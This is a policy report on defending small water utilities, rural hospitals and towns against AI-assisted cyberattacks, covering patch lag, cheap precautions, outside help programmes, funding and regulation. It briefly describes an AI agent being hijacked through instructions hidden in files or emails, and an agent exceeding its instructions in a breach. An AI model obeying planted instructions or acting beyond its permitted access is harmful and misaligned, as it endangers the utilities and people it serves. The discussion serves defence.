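Moonshot tried to limit how much Kimi K3.1 Pro would help attackers. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware.

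The cuts had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar model trained without the cuts. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of tasks, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement. Attacking software probably takes much of the same skill as writing it, which would explain why most of the improvement remained.

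*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Moonshot scored a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%. An attacker who found Kimi K3.1 Pro too weak at hacking could download V4.1-Flash instead, so one developer's restraint delays attackers little unless other developers show the same restraint.

### Why a central discovery does not repair a local machine

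After an AI finds a flaw in a component, somebody has to confirm it and write a fix. Companies that use the component then have to add the fix to their products. Finally, each operator has to learn about the update, check that it won't disrupt the plant, and install it. A browser company can do most of this for its users through automatic updates, but a controller maker usually can't restart a customer's pump to install one.

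IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations by the security company TXOne Networks. Only 15% installed fixes on their OT at least monthly, and organisations in most sectors did so quarterly or less often. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and a similar share feared interrupting operations. The survey covered critical infrastructure in general, so the smallest utilities may be slower.

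Suppose a software maker fixes a flaw two weeks after a restricted model finds it. A plant that updates every quarter would have the fix within about three and a half months, just before a four-month lag ends. A plant that updates once a year would have it in time only about 30% of the time with a four-month lag, or 55% with a seven-month one. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that someone reports the flaw immediately and that every company in the chain acts at once.

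Some old equipment will never get a fix because its maker has stopped supporting it, so the owner has to replace or isolate it. There seems to be no published figure for how long a small utility takes to replace a controller. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace them at an even rate, only 2 to 3% would be due for replacement during a lag of four to seven months.

Publishing a fix can raise the risk for slow operators, since attackers can study it to find the flaw it corrects. IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. The 2026 figure may be too low, because it excludes recent flaws that attackers will exploit later. But an operator that installs updates quarterly would be too slow even if the true average were a month.

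Finding vulnerabilities faster also means more updates to install. In October 2026, a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures was nicknamed "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that it strained the specialists who respond to attacks, but sees their effort to patch so much software as a sign that the system is working. This is less reassuring for towns that have no such specialists.

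### Who gains from the delay?

Limits on access help some small organisations. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony for an association of large AI developers, Meserole (2026) argues that defenders should get advanced capabilities first so they can find weaknesses before attackers do. One fix to an operating system can protect a rural clinic outside Glasswing if its computers update automatically. Ransomware usually spreads through ordinary office computers, so hospitals and town halls probably gain more than water plants do. The limits also delay criminals' access to the best models, whether or not anyone uses the time to fix software.

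But no software maker can fix a password that a contractor left unchanged on a controller in Minnesota. Withholding Mythos Preview would not have stopped the July attacks or the firewall break-ins that Amazon studied.

The delay was also shorter for weak networks, whose operators are the least able to prepare. It lasted less than four months rather than seven, because attacking these networks doesn't take the best model. In April, UK AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack them on its own once inside. UK AISI and CAISI later reached the same judgement about Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish by 27 July.

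## What can protect an organisation that has no security staff?

An organisation with no security staff benefits most from precautions that need little attention after setup. Monitoring and frequent updates are harder to sustain because someone has to keep acting on them. WaterISAC's *Cybersecurity Fundamentals for Water and Wastewater Utilities* (2025) follows a similar order in its guidance for small systems, covering emergency plans and exposed control systems before monitoring.

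Many utilities still lack basic protections. AWWA's *Is your utility vulnerable to cyberattacks?* (2025) reports that EPA found critical vulnerabilities at 55% of the 160 utilities it had inspected in the past year. EPA may have chosen utilities it was already worried about, so the national share could be lower.

### Precautions that need little upkeep

Taking controllers off the public internet closes the route that attackers used against US water systems in July 2026, no matter how good the attackers' tools are. It requires no new equipment, but staff then have to visit the controllers in person. For a town with three pumping sites, two half-hour visits to each site every day would cost about $33,000 a year at $30 an hour. The town would also lose after-hours alarms and fault diagnosis by a distant supplier, two benefits of remote access that American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal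 Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* describes.

A utility that needs remote access can put a protected gateway in front of its controllers, which makes users prove who they are before they reach any equipment. This may cost less than repeatedly driving to the equipment, but someone has to install the gateway and keep it up to date. In *Research-Driven Resilience*, Corman (2026) told Congress that anyone who can't afford to protect a system shouldn't connect it.

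Changing default passwords stops an intruder from logging in with a password printed in the manual. It takes a few hours if staff know which devices they have, but many don't. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that IT consultants often install equipment at water utilities and leave without documenting their work. An operator may worry about locking out the contractor who repairs the controls. Some equipment is too old to support modern security features. A new password may add little protection to such a machine, so it has to stay off the internet.

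Separating the office network from the control network makes it harder for an intruder who got in through a clerk's email to reach the pumps. The server that Claude picked out in Monterrey was a valuable target because it linked the two. A tiny utility that uses one computer for both billing and pumps would need a second computer. A larger one needs a firewall and a specialist to rearrange its connections. But managers often want plant readings on their office computers, and each new connection between the networks weakens the separation.

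An offline backup is a copy that attackers cannot reach through the network. It lets the organisation rebuild its systems without paying a ransom, but it doesn't prevent a break-in or the theft of patient records. A small office needs a couple of storage drives and someone to swap them regularly, while a hospital needs far more storage and more time to restore its records. American University recommends that utilities also back up their controllers' programs, which attackers altered in 2023 and 2026. Backups tend to lapse because nobody needs one until an emergency, and a utility may not have a copy of a program that its contractor wrote.

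Practising manual operation can shorten the disruption an attack causes, though it doesn't keep attackers out. AWWA describes a small Indiana plant that switched to manual control after an attack in 2024. At a Texas facility the same year, a tank overflowed for 30 minutes. Practice takes staff time, and a morning's drill in a two-person department leaves other work undone. Corman warns that some equipment has no manual backup and some doesn't work without an internet connection, which a utility should check before buying.

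Mechanical safeguards can limit the damage even when an attacker has full control of the computers. One example is a pressure arrestor, which keeps excessive pressure from damaging pipes and has no network connection, no password to change and no software to update. Corman runs a project called UnDisruptable27 that helps utilities choose such devices and sometimes pays for them. It concentrates on the water supply to hospitals, most of which can operate for only two to four hours without water. The project plans to work with a dozen communities, out of about 6,000 towns with hospitals. By May 2026 one community had chosen five fixes, so it is too early to know how much they help.

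### An $8,850 upgrade in Algonac

Around late July 2026, attackers targeted the cellular modems that connect the water plant in Algonac, Michigan, to its remote controllers. *Algonac, Michigan, water plant hit in cyberattack on cellular modems* (Topping, 2026) reports that the city contained the attack without significant effects on its operations. The city then approved an $8,850 upgrade to modems that have firewalls and accept connections only from approved addresses.

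The plant supplies an average of 1.5 million gallons a day, enough for about 15,000 people at roughly 100 gallons each, so the upgrade costs about 60 cents per person. The total cost is less than one month's pay for a specialist earning $120,000 a year, and about a quarter of the yearly cost of site visits in the example above.

The new modems should block anyone connecting from an unapproved address, even someone who has learned a controller's password. They would not stop someone who had broken into a computer at an approved address, such as a contractor's. Algonac shares a controls contractor with Brown City and Alpena Township, two other Michigan communities that suffered attacks, though no public evidence suggests that attackers compromised the contractor. Someone also has to keep the modems updated and change the list of approved addresses when the city changes contractors.

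Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers reached Algonac's modems, so it is unclear whether the new ones would have stopped them. Council records from mid-September do not indicate that anyone had installed the new modems.

Alpena Township has moved more slowly. The Alpena News' *Alpena Township board tables SCADA upgrade after July cyberattack* (2026) reports that trustees postponed until September a $14,495 plan to replace cellular equipment. According to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*, water and sewer services never stopped and the township restored its remote monitoring, but it remained unclear whether its older modems were secure. A board may feel little pressure to act quickly when customers don't notice an attack.

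### Help from outside

Small utilities can get plenty of free advice, but many have nobody to act on it. Several programmes therefore provide people to help, as well as written guidance.

The largest new service is the Water Watch Center, which the National Rural Water Association and the volunteer group DEF CON Franklin launched in August 2026. The center pays five security firms to monitor water utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. When the monitoring software detects a possible attack, the firm sends the utility a report. The utility can then fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer. Volunteers also connect utilities to the service, because connecting them turned out to be one of the most expensive parts of the work.

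More than 100 water systems had contacted the center by late November (Teale 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). The help consists of free monitoring and consultations (Geller 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). Contacting the center is only the first step, so fewer than 100 utilities may have working monitoring.

At the current pace, the centre would need more than a century to hear from all of the roughly 45,000 community systems small enough to qualify. The centre is still new, and its organisers hope to reach tens of thousands of them, but that would take much more money than they have.

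| Programme | Water utilities reached | Share of about 50,000 community systems |
|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center | More than 100 in contact | About 0.2% |
| Cyber Readiness Institute pilot | 72 started, 43 finished | About 0.1% |
| DEF CON Franklin volunteers | 21 | About 0.04% |
| Project Watershed 250 | No number announced at launch | Unknown |

DEF CON Franklin's volunteer scheme began in November 2024 with six utilities in four states, according to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2024). By August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported, it had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities, or about one new utility a month. The volunteers help staff change passwords, map networks and write plans for responding to an attack, which almost none of the utilities had. The scheme was still working with six of the 21, partly by design, since most volunteers solve a particular problem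 and then stay available by phone. Some utilities also dropped out because lead pipes or chemical contamination took up their time.

Wilder, Idaho, a city of about 1,500 people, benefited more from the scheme. After a handful of meetings with a volunteer, its public works superintendent, Chelsie Johnson, made a series of improvements. She then showed colleagues from neighbouring cities how to set up a second login check. If such sharing happens often, the scheme's reach is greater than the table shows.

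Franklin also studied the free services that security companies offer to utilities and found most of them useless to small utilities. Jake Braun, who founded Franklin, called these offers "free like a puppy". Some required the utility to buy an expensive device first, and others produced data that only a paid consultant could interpret.

The Cyber Readiness Institute has published more detailed results, but its main claim about coaching doesn't match its numbers. It reports that 76.7% of utilities with a coach finished its training, compared with 23.3% of those without one. Of the 72 utilities that started, 60 had a coach and 12 did not, so those rates would produce about 49 finishers rather than the actual 43. The percentages fit if they are shares of the 43 finishers, of whom 33 had a coach and 10 did not. In that case, 55% of utilities with a coach finished, compared with 83% of those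 without one.

Coaching may still have helped, because utilities that declined a coach may already have been more capable. The pilot also trained 551 employees and contractors, but it measured whether they finished and how confident they felt, not whether their utilities became harder to break into.

Its recruitment results are more useful. More than half of the utilities that joined through an industry association finished, compared with a third of the rest. This supports the Water Watch Center's approach, because the National Rural Water Association's state affiliates already serve more than 31,000 utilities. The institute suggests adding security to the association's "circuit rider" programme, which already gives rural systems technical help.

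The White House chose Texas for a six-month pilot called Project Watershed 250, which began on 31 August. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) lists 13 companies providing free services, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos. Texas Cyber Command promises security assessments and hands-on repairs in *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026). The repairs matter most for utilities that couldn't act on an assessment without help. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, so reaching 100 of them would cover little more than 1%. The pilot runs until the end of February 2027, and no results are available yet.

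Rural hospitals and towns can get some help from cybersecurity clinics, which are often based at universities and work in 29 states, according to Corman. The clinics offer cities, schools, hospitals and small utilities free risk assessments, tests for weaknesses and help with writing policies. A clinic can find a hospital's security problems, but the hospital still needs someone to watch its network at night.

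The Center for Internet Security's *Multiply Endpoint Security's Force at Your Public Utility* advertises a shared service that provides round-the-clock monitoring for state, local and tribal bodies, including many public utilities. A county-owned hospital may qualify, but a private one probably would not. The service protects individual computers, so it may miss an intruder who reaches a controller directly through a modem. There seem to be no published figures on how much the clinics or this service reduce successful attacks.

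### What can AI do for these defenders?

AI could help small organisations check their settings, understand alerts and write recovery plans, and it could help one provider monitor many clients. Of these uses, checking settings has the best measurements, but they come from an organisation with plenty of experts.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test of the institute's own research platform. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in AI fees, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed that route.

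The fees were small compared with the staff time required. Asking a model to review the platform's code was the easiest method to set up, but it produced the most false or exaggerated warnings. Some concerned deliberate design choices, and others described problems that the engineers had already dealt with elsewhere. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort them, and this method took more human time than any other. A village clerk with the same list could not tell which warnings to act on.

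A small water utility may not need AI to find its worst problems, because a short checklist would reveal a controller on the public internet or an unchanged factory password. AI checks are likely to be more useful to a hospital or a town hall, which may have hundreds of computers and online accounts with complicated permissions.

AI could be most useful for writing recovery plans. Some utilities in the Cyber Readiness Institute's pilot said they lacked the time to complete their policies even with templates. A model can take an operator through a series of prompts and turn the answers into a plain-language draft. It lacks local details, such as which valve sticks or who has the key to the pumping station, so staff still have to check the plan and practise it. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI-written plans help small organisations recover faster.

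AI can also turn a technical alert into a simple instruction, such as unplugging one computer and calling the provider. That helps only if the monitoring raises an alert. Small organisations are more likely to have basic alerting systems, and in AISI's exercise a basic commercial one flagged none of the AI agent's activity. A more advanced system recognised some of it.

AI could save the most work in monitoring many small clients. In a hypothetical example, if 10,000 utilities each generated one alert a day and a person needed ten minutes to examine each, the work would take more than 200 analysts working eight-hour days. If AI dismissed 95% of the alerts, about ten analysts could examine the rest. But if ten of the day's alerts were real attacks and the AI wrongly dismissed one in ten of those, one utility a day would have an intruder nobody was looking for. Clients could not judge whether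 the saving was worth that risk unless providers published how many real attacks their systems miss.

### Does AI favour defenders here?

AI plausibly helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can examine their own systems openly, with full access, and fix flaws before anyone attacks. When a software company fixes a flaw in its product, it can also protect thousands of customers at once, which is the idea behind Project Glasswing.

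The argument assumes that someone will act on the findings. Braun described a utility with only two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. He told Cybersecurity Dive that Franklin could send them alerts all day, but "there's nobody to go do anything with it". An attacker using AI needs only one weakness that still works, so faster warnings do little for a utility that hasn't dealt with last month's.

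It also assumes that a fix exists, which isn't true of some old equipment, and that the fix reaches the machine. Corman points out that industrial equipment often contains open-source components that nobody has listed. Even after volunteers repair a component, the manufacturer may not realise that its controllers need the update.

Letting an AI agent make the repairs itself would save labour, but an agent with access to the controls could misread a sensor and stop the wrong pump. An attacker could also take over the agent, perhaps by hiding instructions in a file or email that it reads, and gain the same access. Agents can also exceed their instructions without any attacker, as OpenAI's did in the Medicare breach. For now, a small utility is safer giving an AI tool copies of its settings and logs and having a person make any changes, even though the utility is short of staff time.

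AI probably helps defenders more than attackers at software companies and well-staffed providers, which can act on what it finds. At a utility with exposed controllers and nobody to respond, it is more likely to help the attacker. The utility can change that cheaply by protecting or disconnecting a few controllers, which leaves an attacker's AI much less to target. A rural hospital can't do the same with its records, scanners and pharmacy links because staff need them all day, so it depends much more on outside help that continues after the first visit.

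## Who pays for the security of small utilities, hospitals and towns?

Someone has to pay for ongoing outside help every year, and in the United States that is mostly local customers or taxpayers. Federal support has shrunk since 2025, and the largest plan to expand it for the water sector, a Senate bill from August 2026, has not yet provided any money.

### Why each place spends too little

A town council considering a security measure compares its cost with the losses it would prevent in that town, but an attack can also harm people elsewhere. When ransomware disrupted four San Diego hospitals in 2021, more ambulances went to two neighbouring emergency departments. In 2019, the state of Texas paid to help 23 local governments recover from cyberattacks. If Iran was behind the July attacks, a village that secures its controllers is also contributing to national defence, which water bills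 don't normally fund.

In a hypothetical example, a security measure costs a town $10,000 a year and prevents average annual losses of $6,000 in the town and $9,000 elsewhere. The total benefit is $15,000 a year, but the town would lose $4,000 a year if it paid alone, so the council rejects the measure. A federal contribution of $5,000 a year would make it worthwhile for the town, and those outside the town would still come out ahead.

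This is an argument for sharing the cost, but cost sharing doesn't help a town that cannot find its own $5,000. Outside money has to cover nearly everything for places that far below the cyber poverty line. Free help after an attack weakens the incentive to prepare, because a town that expects the state to send a team has less to lose from being unprepared.

### Federal money in December 2026

The main federal source of cybersecurity funding for towns was the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program. It provided $1 billion over four years under the 2021 infrastructure law, according to Dowdall in *Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*. It was for governments, so it offered little to private hospitals or to the private owners of more than half of the smallest water systems.

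The programme's legal authority lapsed in September 2025. Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026, but without money for new grants, according to StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants* (2025). MeriTalk reported that it then lapsed again. A spending agreement would have extended it to the end of September, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (2026) reports that Congress had still not renewed it for the long term by 1 September. The House had passed a bill to fund it through 2033, but the Senate had not.

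State and local associations asked the Senate in June for $300 million for one year. In November, technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). The next chance comes when the government's temporary budget expires on 11 December, according to NACo's *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and the incoming chair of the House homeland security committee wants to extend the grants and do more for water, according to Starks's *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (2026).

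Local bodies have also lost free help from MS-ISAC, which served 18,000 organisations, including public hospitals and utilities. Quinlan describes MS-ISAC's loss of federal funding as partial, but the counties' association, where Dowdall works, reports that MS-ISAC has lost all of it. Some federal money could still reach MS-ISAC indirectly, because governments may spend their cybersecurity grants on membership, according to CIS's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. But Congress has stopped funding the programme that provides those grants. In June, Senator Mark Warner proposed restoring direct support, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026).

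CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, cut its staff by nearly a third and is now trying to hire again, Starks reports. Hiring may take a while, and the agency is on the same temporary budget as the rest of the government. More broadly, the administration plans to "increasingly defer to state and local governments", according to Hinchman of the GAO, quoted in *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Threaten Water Sector, Experts Say* (Willson, 2026). Hinchman added that the administration had not yet given details.

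EPA still makes grants for water security, but small systems cannot get the best-known ones. Those go only to systems serving at least 10,000 people, which rules out about 45,000 of the 50,000 community systems. On 31 August 2026 EPA announced $11.75 million for ten projects at midsize and large drinking water systems. The money also covers protection against extreme weather. EPA (2025) announced a similar round offering just over $9 million. If EPA had divided the $11.75 million among the 45,000 excluded systems, each would have received about $260.

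### What would $600 million a year buy?

A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar would authorise far more: $300 million a year for drinking water and another $300 million a year for wastewater from 2027 to 2032, according to the text of the U.S. Senate's *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026). It would also set security standards. The CyberScoop op-ed gives the total correctly but calls the bill the "Water Safety Shield Act", while The Record's *Senate Democrats introduce bill to distribute $300 million annually* reports $300 million a year for both kinds of system combined.

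The U.S. Senate record lists the bill as S. 5368, introduced on 7 August and referred to the Committee on Environment and Public Works. There is no sign of a vote since then. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new majority should help, but Republicans and the water industry have long fought federal security standards (Willson, 2026, *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*).

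Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to appropriate the money in separate spending laws. *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, also says that the money would go through state revolving funds. These funds mainly make low-interest loans, although they can forgive some of the debt of poor communities. A utility might therefore have to repay part of its share.

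Dividing $600 million by 50,000 community water systems gives $12,000 each, but that counts the wastewater money as well.

| Annual sum | Divided among | Average per system |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | 50,000 community water systems | $12,000 |
| $300 million for drinking water | 50,000 community water systems | $6,000 |
| $300 million for drinking water | 150,000 public water systems of all kinds | $2,000 |
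| $300 million for wastewater | 16,500 wastewater systems | About $18,000 |

The bill makes all public water systems eligible, not just community ones, so the literal figure for drinking water is $2,000. But many non-community systems, such as those at campgrounds, have no computerised controls to protect, so the $6,000 figure for community systems is more useful.

A utility with $12,000 could buy Algonac's new modems and have some money left over. With $6,000, it could buy about two-thirds of them, or 90 hours of work from a specialist who earns $120,000 a year. Those hours would be enough to list the equipment, change the passwords and put the controllers behind a protected gateway, but far too little for someone to watch the network every night.

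The bill directs states to prioritize the systems with the greatest need for staff, expertise or money, rather than split the funds equally. If the drinking water share went to the neediest tenth, 5,000 systems would average $60,000 a year each, and the other 45,000 would get nothing. States would also have to identify the neediest systems, which is difficult when nobody knows what share of the smallest systems take basic precautions.

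A smaller House proposal would give infrastructure operators free access to the most advanced AI models instead of cash. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) describes it as a $100 million pilot. Like OpenAI's credits, it would most help organisations that already have someone to act on the results.

### Can states and hospital funds fill the gap?

State lawmakers and members of Congress proposed new funding after the summer attacks (Teale, 2026, *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks*). It is too early to tell how much will reach small utilities. Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee told a House committee that attacks, including AI-powered ones, were overwhelming many states' own security resources (White, *US states urge Congress to renew cybersecurity grants*).

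Rural hospitals have access to a much larger fund, the Rural Health Transformation Program, created by a 2025 federal law. It gives states $50 billion over five years, some of which they can spend on cybersecurity. If states spent 1% of it on security, that would average $50,000 a year for each of the country's roughly 2,000 rural hospitals.

The money may not go to security, which has to compete with recruiting doctors and keeping wards open. The same law also cuts Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, which many rural hospitals depend on. The fund lasts only five years, so a hospital that uses it to hire a security officer will need another way to pay the salary after that.

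### Insurance and credit ratings

Insurance spreads the cost of an attack over many organisations and many years. It can also encourage precautions, because insurers often ask about backups and login checks before they sell a policy. But it mainly covers the policyholder's own losses and doesn't pay for harm to others, such as the extra ambulances arriving at a neighbouring hospital, so a town still has much the same reason to underspend on security.

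An insurance policy may also not pay out when a town needs it. After ransomware hit Hamilton, Ontario, in 2024, the insurer refused to pay because the city had not finished introducing multi-factor authentication, and taxpayers had to cover about C$18 million. An organisation without security staff is likely to have similar gaps, and may not know that it has answered the insurer's questions wrongly.

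War exclusions are a further problem. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The July attacks were not that severe, but they came during a war and the suspects work for a government. An insurer could dispute a claim for losses from these attacks for months, especially while US agencies have not formally said who was responsible.

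Lenders could in theory push towns to spend more on security. *As AI spreads, Midwest's summer cyberattacks may be just the beginning* (Shea, 2026) describes AI-assisted attacks as a growing threat to communities that are short of cash, and the rating agency Fitch has warned that cyberattacks can be a credit risk for water utilities. If a poor rating added a quarter of a percentage point to the interest on a $5 million debt, a town would pay an extra $12,500 a year, more than Algonac's whole upgrade cost. That might persuade a council, but it won't persuade the owner of a mobile home park with 60 connections, who has never issued a bond and has no credit rating.

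### What did earlier grants achieve?

The best official count comes from the GAO, which found that the state and local programme had provided $172 million for 839 projects by August 2024, according to Route Fifty's *Government funding deal reups cyber grant program* (2025). That is about $205,000 per project. Almost three years after the law passed, the total was only about a sixth of the $1 billion, although some of the money was not yet available.

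Project counts show where the money went, but not whether attackers broke into fewer towns. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of towns that received help with similar towns that did not. Dowdall writes that the grants helped smaller counties begin to adopt basic precautions. That is plausible, but the counties' association is lobbying to have the grants renewed.

There is even less evidence on paperwork. Small towns did not have to apply to Washington themselves, because states received the money and had to direct at least 80% of it to local services. SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) notes some criticism of the matching requirement, which made recipients cover part of the cost, rising from 10% in the first year to 40% in the last. On a $205,000 project, 40% is $82,000, which most villages cannot afford unless the state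 pays it.

### Grants, shared services or regional staff?

Paperwork takes up a larger share of small grants. If applying for a grant and reporting on it takes a clerk 40 hours at $30 an hour, the $1,200 cost is a fifth of a $6,000 grant but only 0.1% of an average EPA award. Small grants to individual utilities make sense for a specific purchase, such as a gateway or a modem, but much less sense for anything that needs ongoing management.

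A state can avoid most of the paperwork by buying a service once and offering it to everyone. SC Media reports that the 80% rule prompted many states to plan this way. Split equally, the proposed drinking water money would give each state $6 million a year for an average of about 1,000 community systems. A state also has influence over suppliers that a village lacks. But like any shared provider, a state service needs good barriers between its clients.

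Regional staff come closest to what small utilities say they lack. $300 million would pay for 2,500 specialists at $120,000 each, or one for every 20 community systems. Each utility would get 90 hours a year, minus travel time, from someone who had seen its equipment and could make the repairs. But specialists are scarce, and hiring 2,500 at once would push up salaries or take people from hospitals and towns.

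The choice between these should depend on how reliable the money is. If Congress lets the grant programme lapse, a gateway bought this year will still work, at least until it needs an update, but a regional specialist will leave when the salary stops. The programme lapsed twice in five months, so temporary federal money is better suited to disconnecting and replacing equipment, and permanent staff need a steadier source of funding.

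### Should customers pay, or small systems merge?

Water customers could be a steadier source of funding. They receive most of the benefit, and Senator Schiff's office points out that they already bear the costs of attacks. Federal grants also make taxpayers in places like Cedar Rapids, which kept its water system off the internet, pay for security in towns that did not. A council that expects a grant next year may also put off a cheap repair this year.

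The costs support part of this case. Algonac's upgrade would cost a town of 500 about $18 per person, once, which is probably affordable. A full-time specialist would cost the same town $240 per person every year, which is clearly unaffordable, but a twentieth of a specialist's time would cost $12 per person a year, or $1 a month. If neighbouring towns can share staff, many could pay without federal help, and the obstacle is partly that nobody has organised the sharing. Systems with 50 or 100 customers would still need a subsidy.

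Another way to use water bills would be to add a national fee. Community water systems serve about 300 million people, so a fee of $1 per person per year would raise about $300 million, the amount in the drinking water half of the Senate bill. City customers would subsidise rural ones, as US telephone customers already do through a fee that supports rural service, but poor households would pay as much as rich ones. Congress would have to vote to create the fee, but the funding would not depend on a yearly vote after that.

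Merging small systems fixes the shortage of operators and engineers as well as security staff. The Netherlands has ten drinking water companies for about 18 million people. Public bodies own them, and customers fund them through their bills. With an average of 1.8 million people per company, a security specialist who costs $120,000 a year would cost each person about seven cents a year.

The Netherlands is also small and densely populated. Two Nebraska towns 30 miles apart cannot cheaply join their pipes, and the richer one may not want to take on the other's debts and old equipment. They could still share managers and staff, but those staff would probably want remote access to both plants, which can expose controllers that were safely offline. Similarly, a rural hospital that joins a large group gains a security department but may lose its records when someone attacks the group, as happened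 at the University of Mississippi's clinics in February.

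## Can legal requirements raise security where money and staff are short?

A legal requirement can make an organisation spend money it already has on security, but it cannot supply more money or staff. US federal law exempts most small water systems, and the main attempts to extend it have stalled. A utility with two employees would probably benefit most from narrow rules that cost little to follow and are easy to check, and from duties on the companies that make, install and run its equipment.

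### What US water law requires

Since 2002 the Safe Drinking Water Act, the main US law on drinking water, has required community systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess threats to their supply and plan for emergencies. EPA's *Risk and Resilience Assessment and Emergency Response Plan Requirements* (2019) explains that the assessment must cover computer security as well as areas such as pipes, chemicals and finances. The law prescribes no standard or method. An employee certifies to EPA that the utility has done the work, and the utility keeps the documents. It must review the assessment every five years.

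A utility could therefore record that its controllers have no passwords, write a plan to add them, and keep its certificate without carrying out the plan.

The 3,300-person threshold exempts about 81% of community water systems, but it looks more sensible when measured by population. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025) counts almost 9,600 systems above the threshold, which together serve nearly 93% of the people who use community systems.

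The July 2026 attacks in Minnesota disrupted utilities in both Braham, which was small enough to be exempt from the requirements, and Plymouth, which was not. Systems serving 3,301 to 49,999 people had to certify their latest assessments by 30 June, less than four weeks before the attacks. Their updated emergency plans may not be due until 31 December.

Enforcement is light. EPA reported at least 100 enforcement actions under this part of the law between 2020 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about 0.2% of the covered systems per year. EPA also has emergency powers. Someone who knowingly signs a false certificate can face criminal charges, but it is not a crime to honestly certify that a poor assessment was done.

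No federal rule specifically requires water utilities to change default passwords, though some accounts make the law sound stricter than it is. *Understanding the Cybersecurity Risks Flooding the Water and Wastewater Systems Sector* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that nearly 70% of inspected utilities had violated basic standards such as changing default passwords. EPA inspectors did find default passwords, but the violations EPA counted were of the law on assessments and plans.

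### The 2023 dispute over inspections

States regularly inspect the wells, pumps, treatment and other parts of public water systems. In March 2023 EPA told states in a memo that it interpreted existing rules as requiring these inspections, called sanitary surveys, to cover OT security too, though states could use an equivalent check instead. Small systems also have sanitary surveys, so the requirement would have covered many that the 3,300-person threshold exempts.

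Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memo in a federal appeals court in April, and two trade associations, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, joined them. The states argued that EPA had presented a new rule as an interpretation and issued it without the required public notice, according to NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023). The associations also argued that Congress had already created a separate process for water cybersecurity, according to Industrial Cyber's *EPA withdraws controversial cybersecurity memorandum amid legal battle with states, water associations*.

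The challengers also had practical objections. AWWA warned that the public might be able to obtain survey results, which would reveal a utility's weaknesses to attackers. It also warned that states lacked the resources and procedures to carry out the checks. Iowa objected to the cost. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023) says that the mandate hurt the 93% of the state's systems that serve 25 to 3,300 people, and would have raised water bills "with no benefit".

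The court suspended the memo on 12 July 2023. EPA withdrew it on 12 October because of the lawsuit, according to the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators' *EPA Withdraws Memorandum Requiring Cybersecurity Assessments in Sanitary Surveys* (2023). The court therefore never finally decided whether EPA had the authority it claimed.

The objection about expertise was reasonable, since someone trained to inspect wells may not be able to judge a computer network. But an inspector with a short checklist can ask whether a controller is connected to the internet and whether anyone has changed its password. Six weeks after EPA withdrew the memo, attackers interfered with the pumping station in Aliquippa through an exposed controller, the kind of weakness such a checklist could have found. The attack cast doubt on the claim that there would be no benefit.

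### Two proposals for water standards

The bill from Senators Klobuchar and Schiff would give EPA the clear authority it lacked in 2023. According to CyberScoop, the bill would create tiered standards for different systems. Willson reports that EPA could require utilities to fix weaknesses it identified, and that large utilities would have to undergo security evaluations. Schiff's office told Willson that the senator might try to add the bill to a larger package before the end of the year.

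Supporters of mandates can point to Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, who told Willson that the precautions missing in the July attacks were basic and that specialists had known about them for decades. But Republicans and water industry groups have long opposed federal mandates, and for most of two decades lawmakers have been reluctant to impose new duties on the smallest systems. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee handling the bill, said that utilities need more resources because they "don't know what to ask for".

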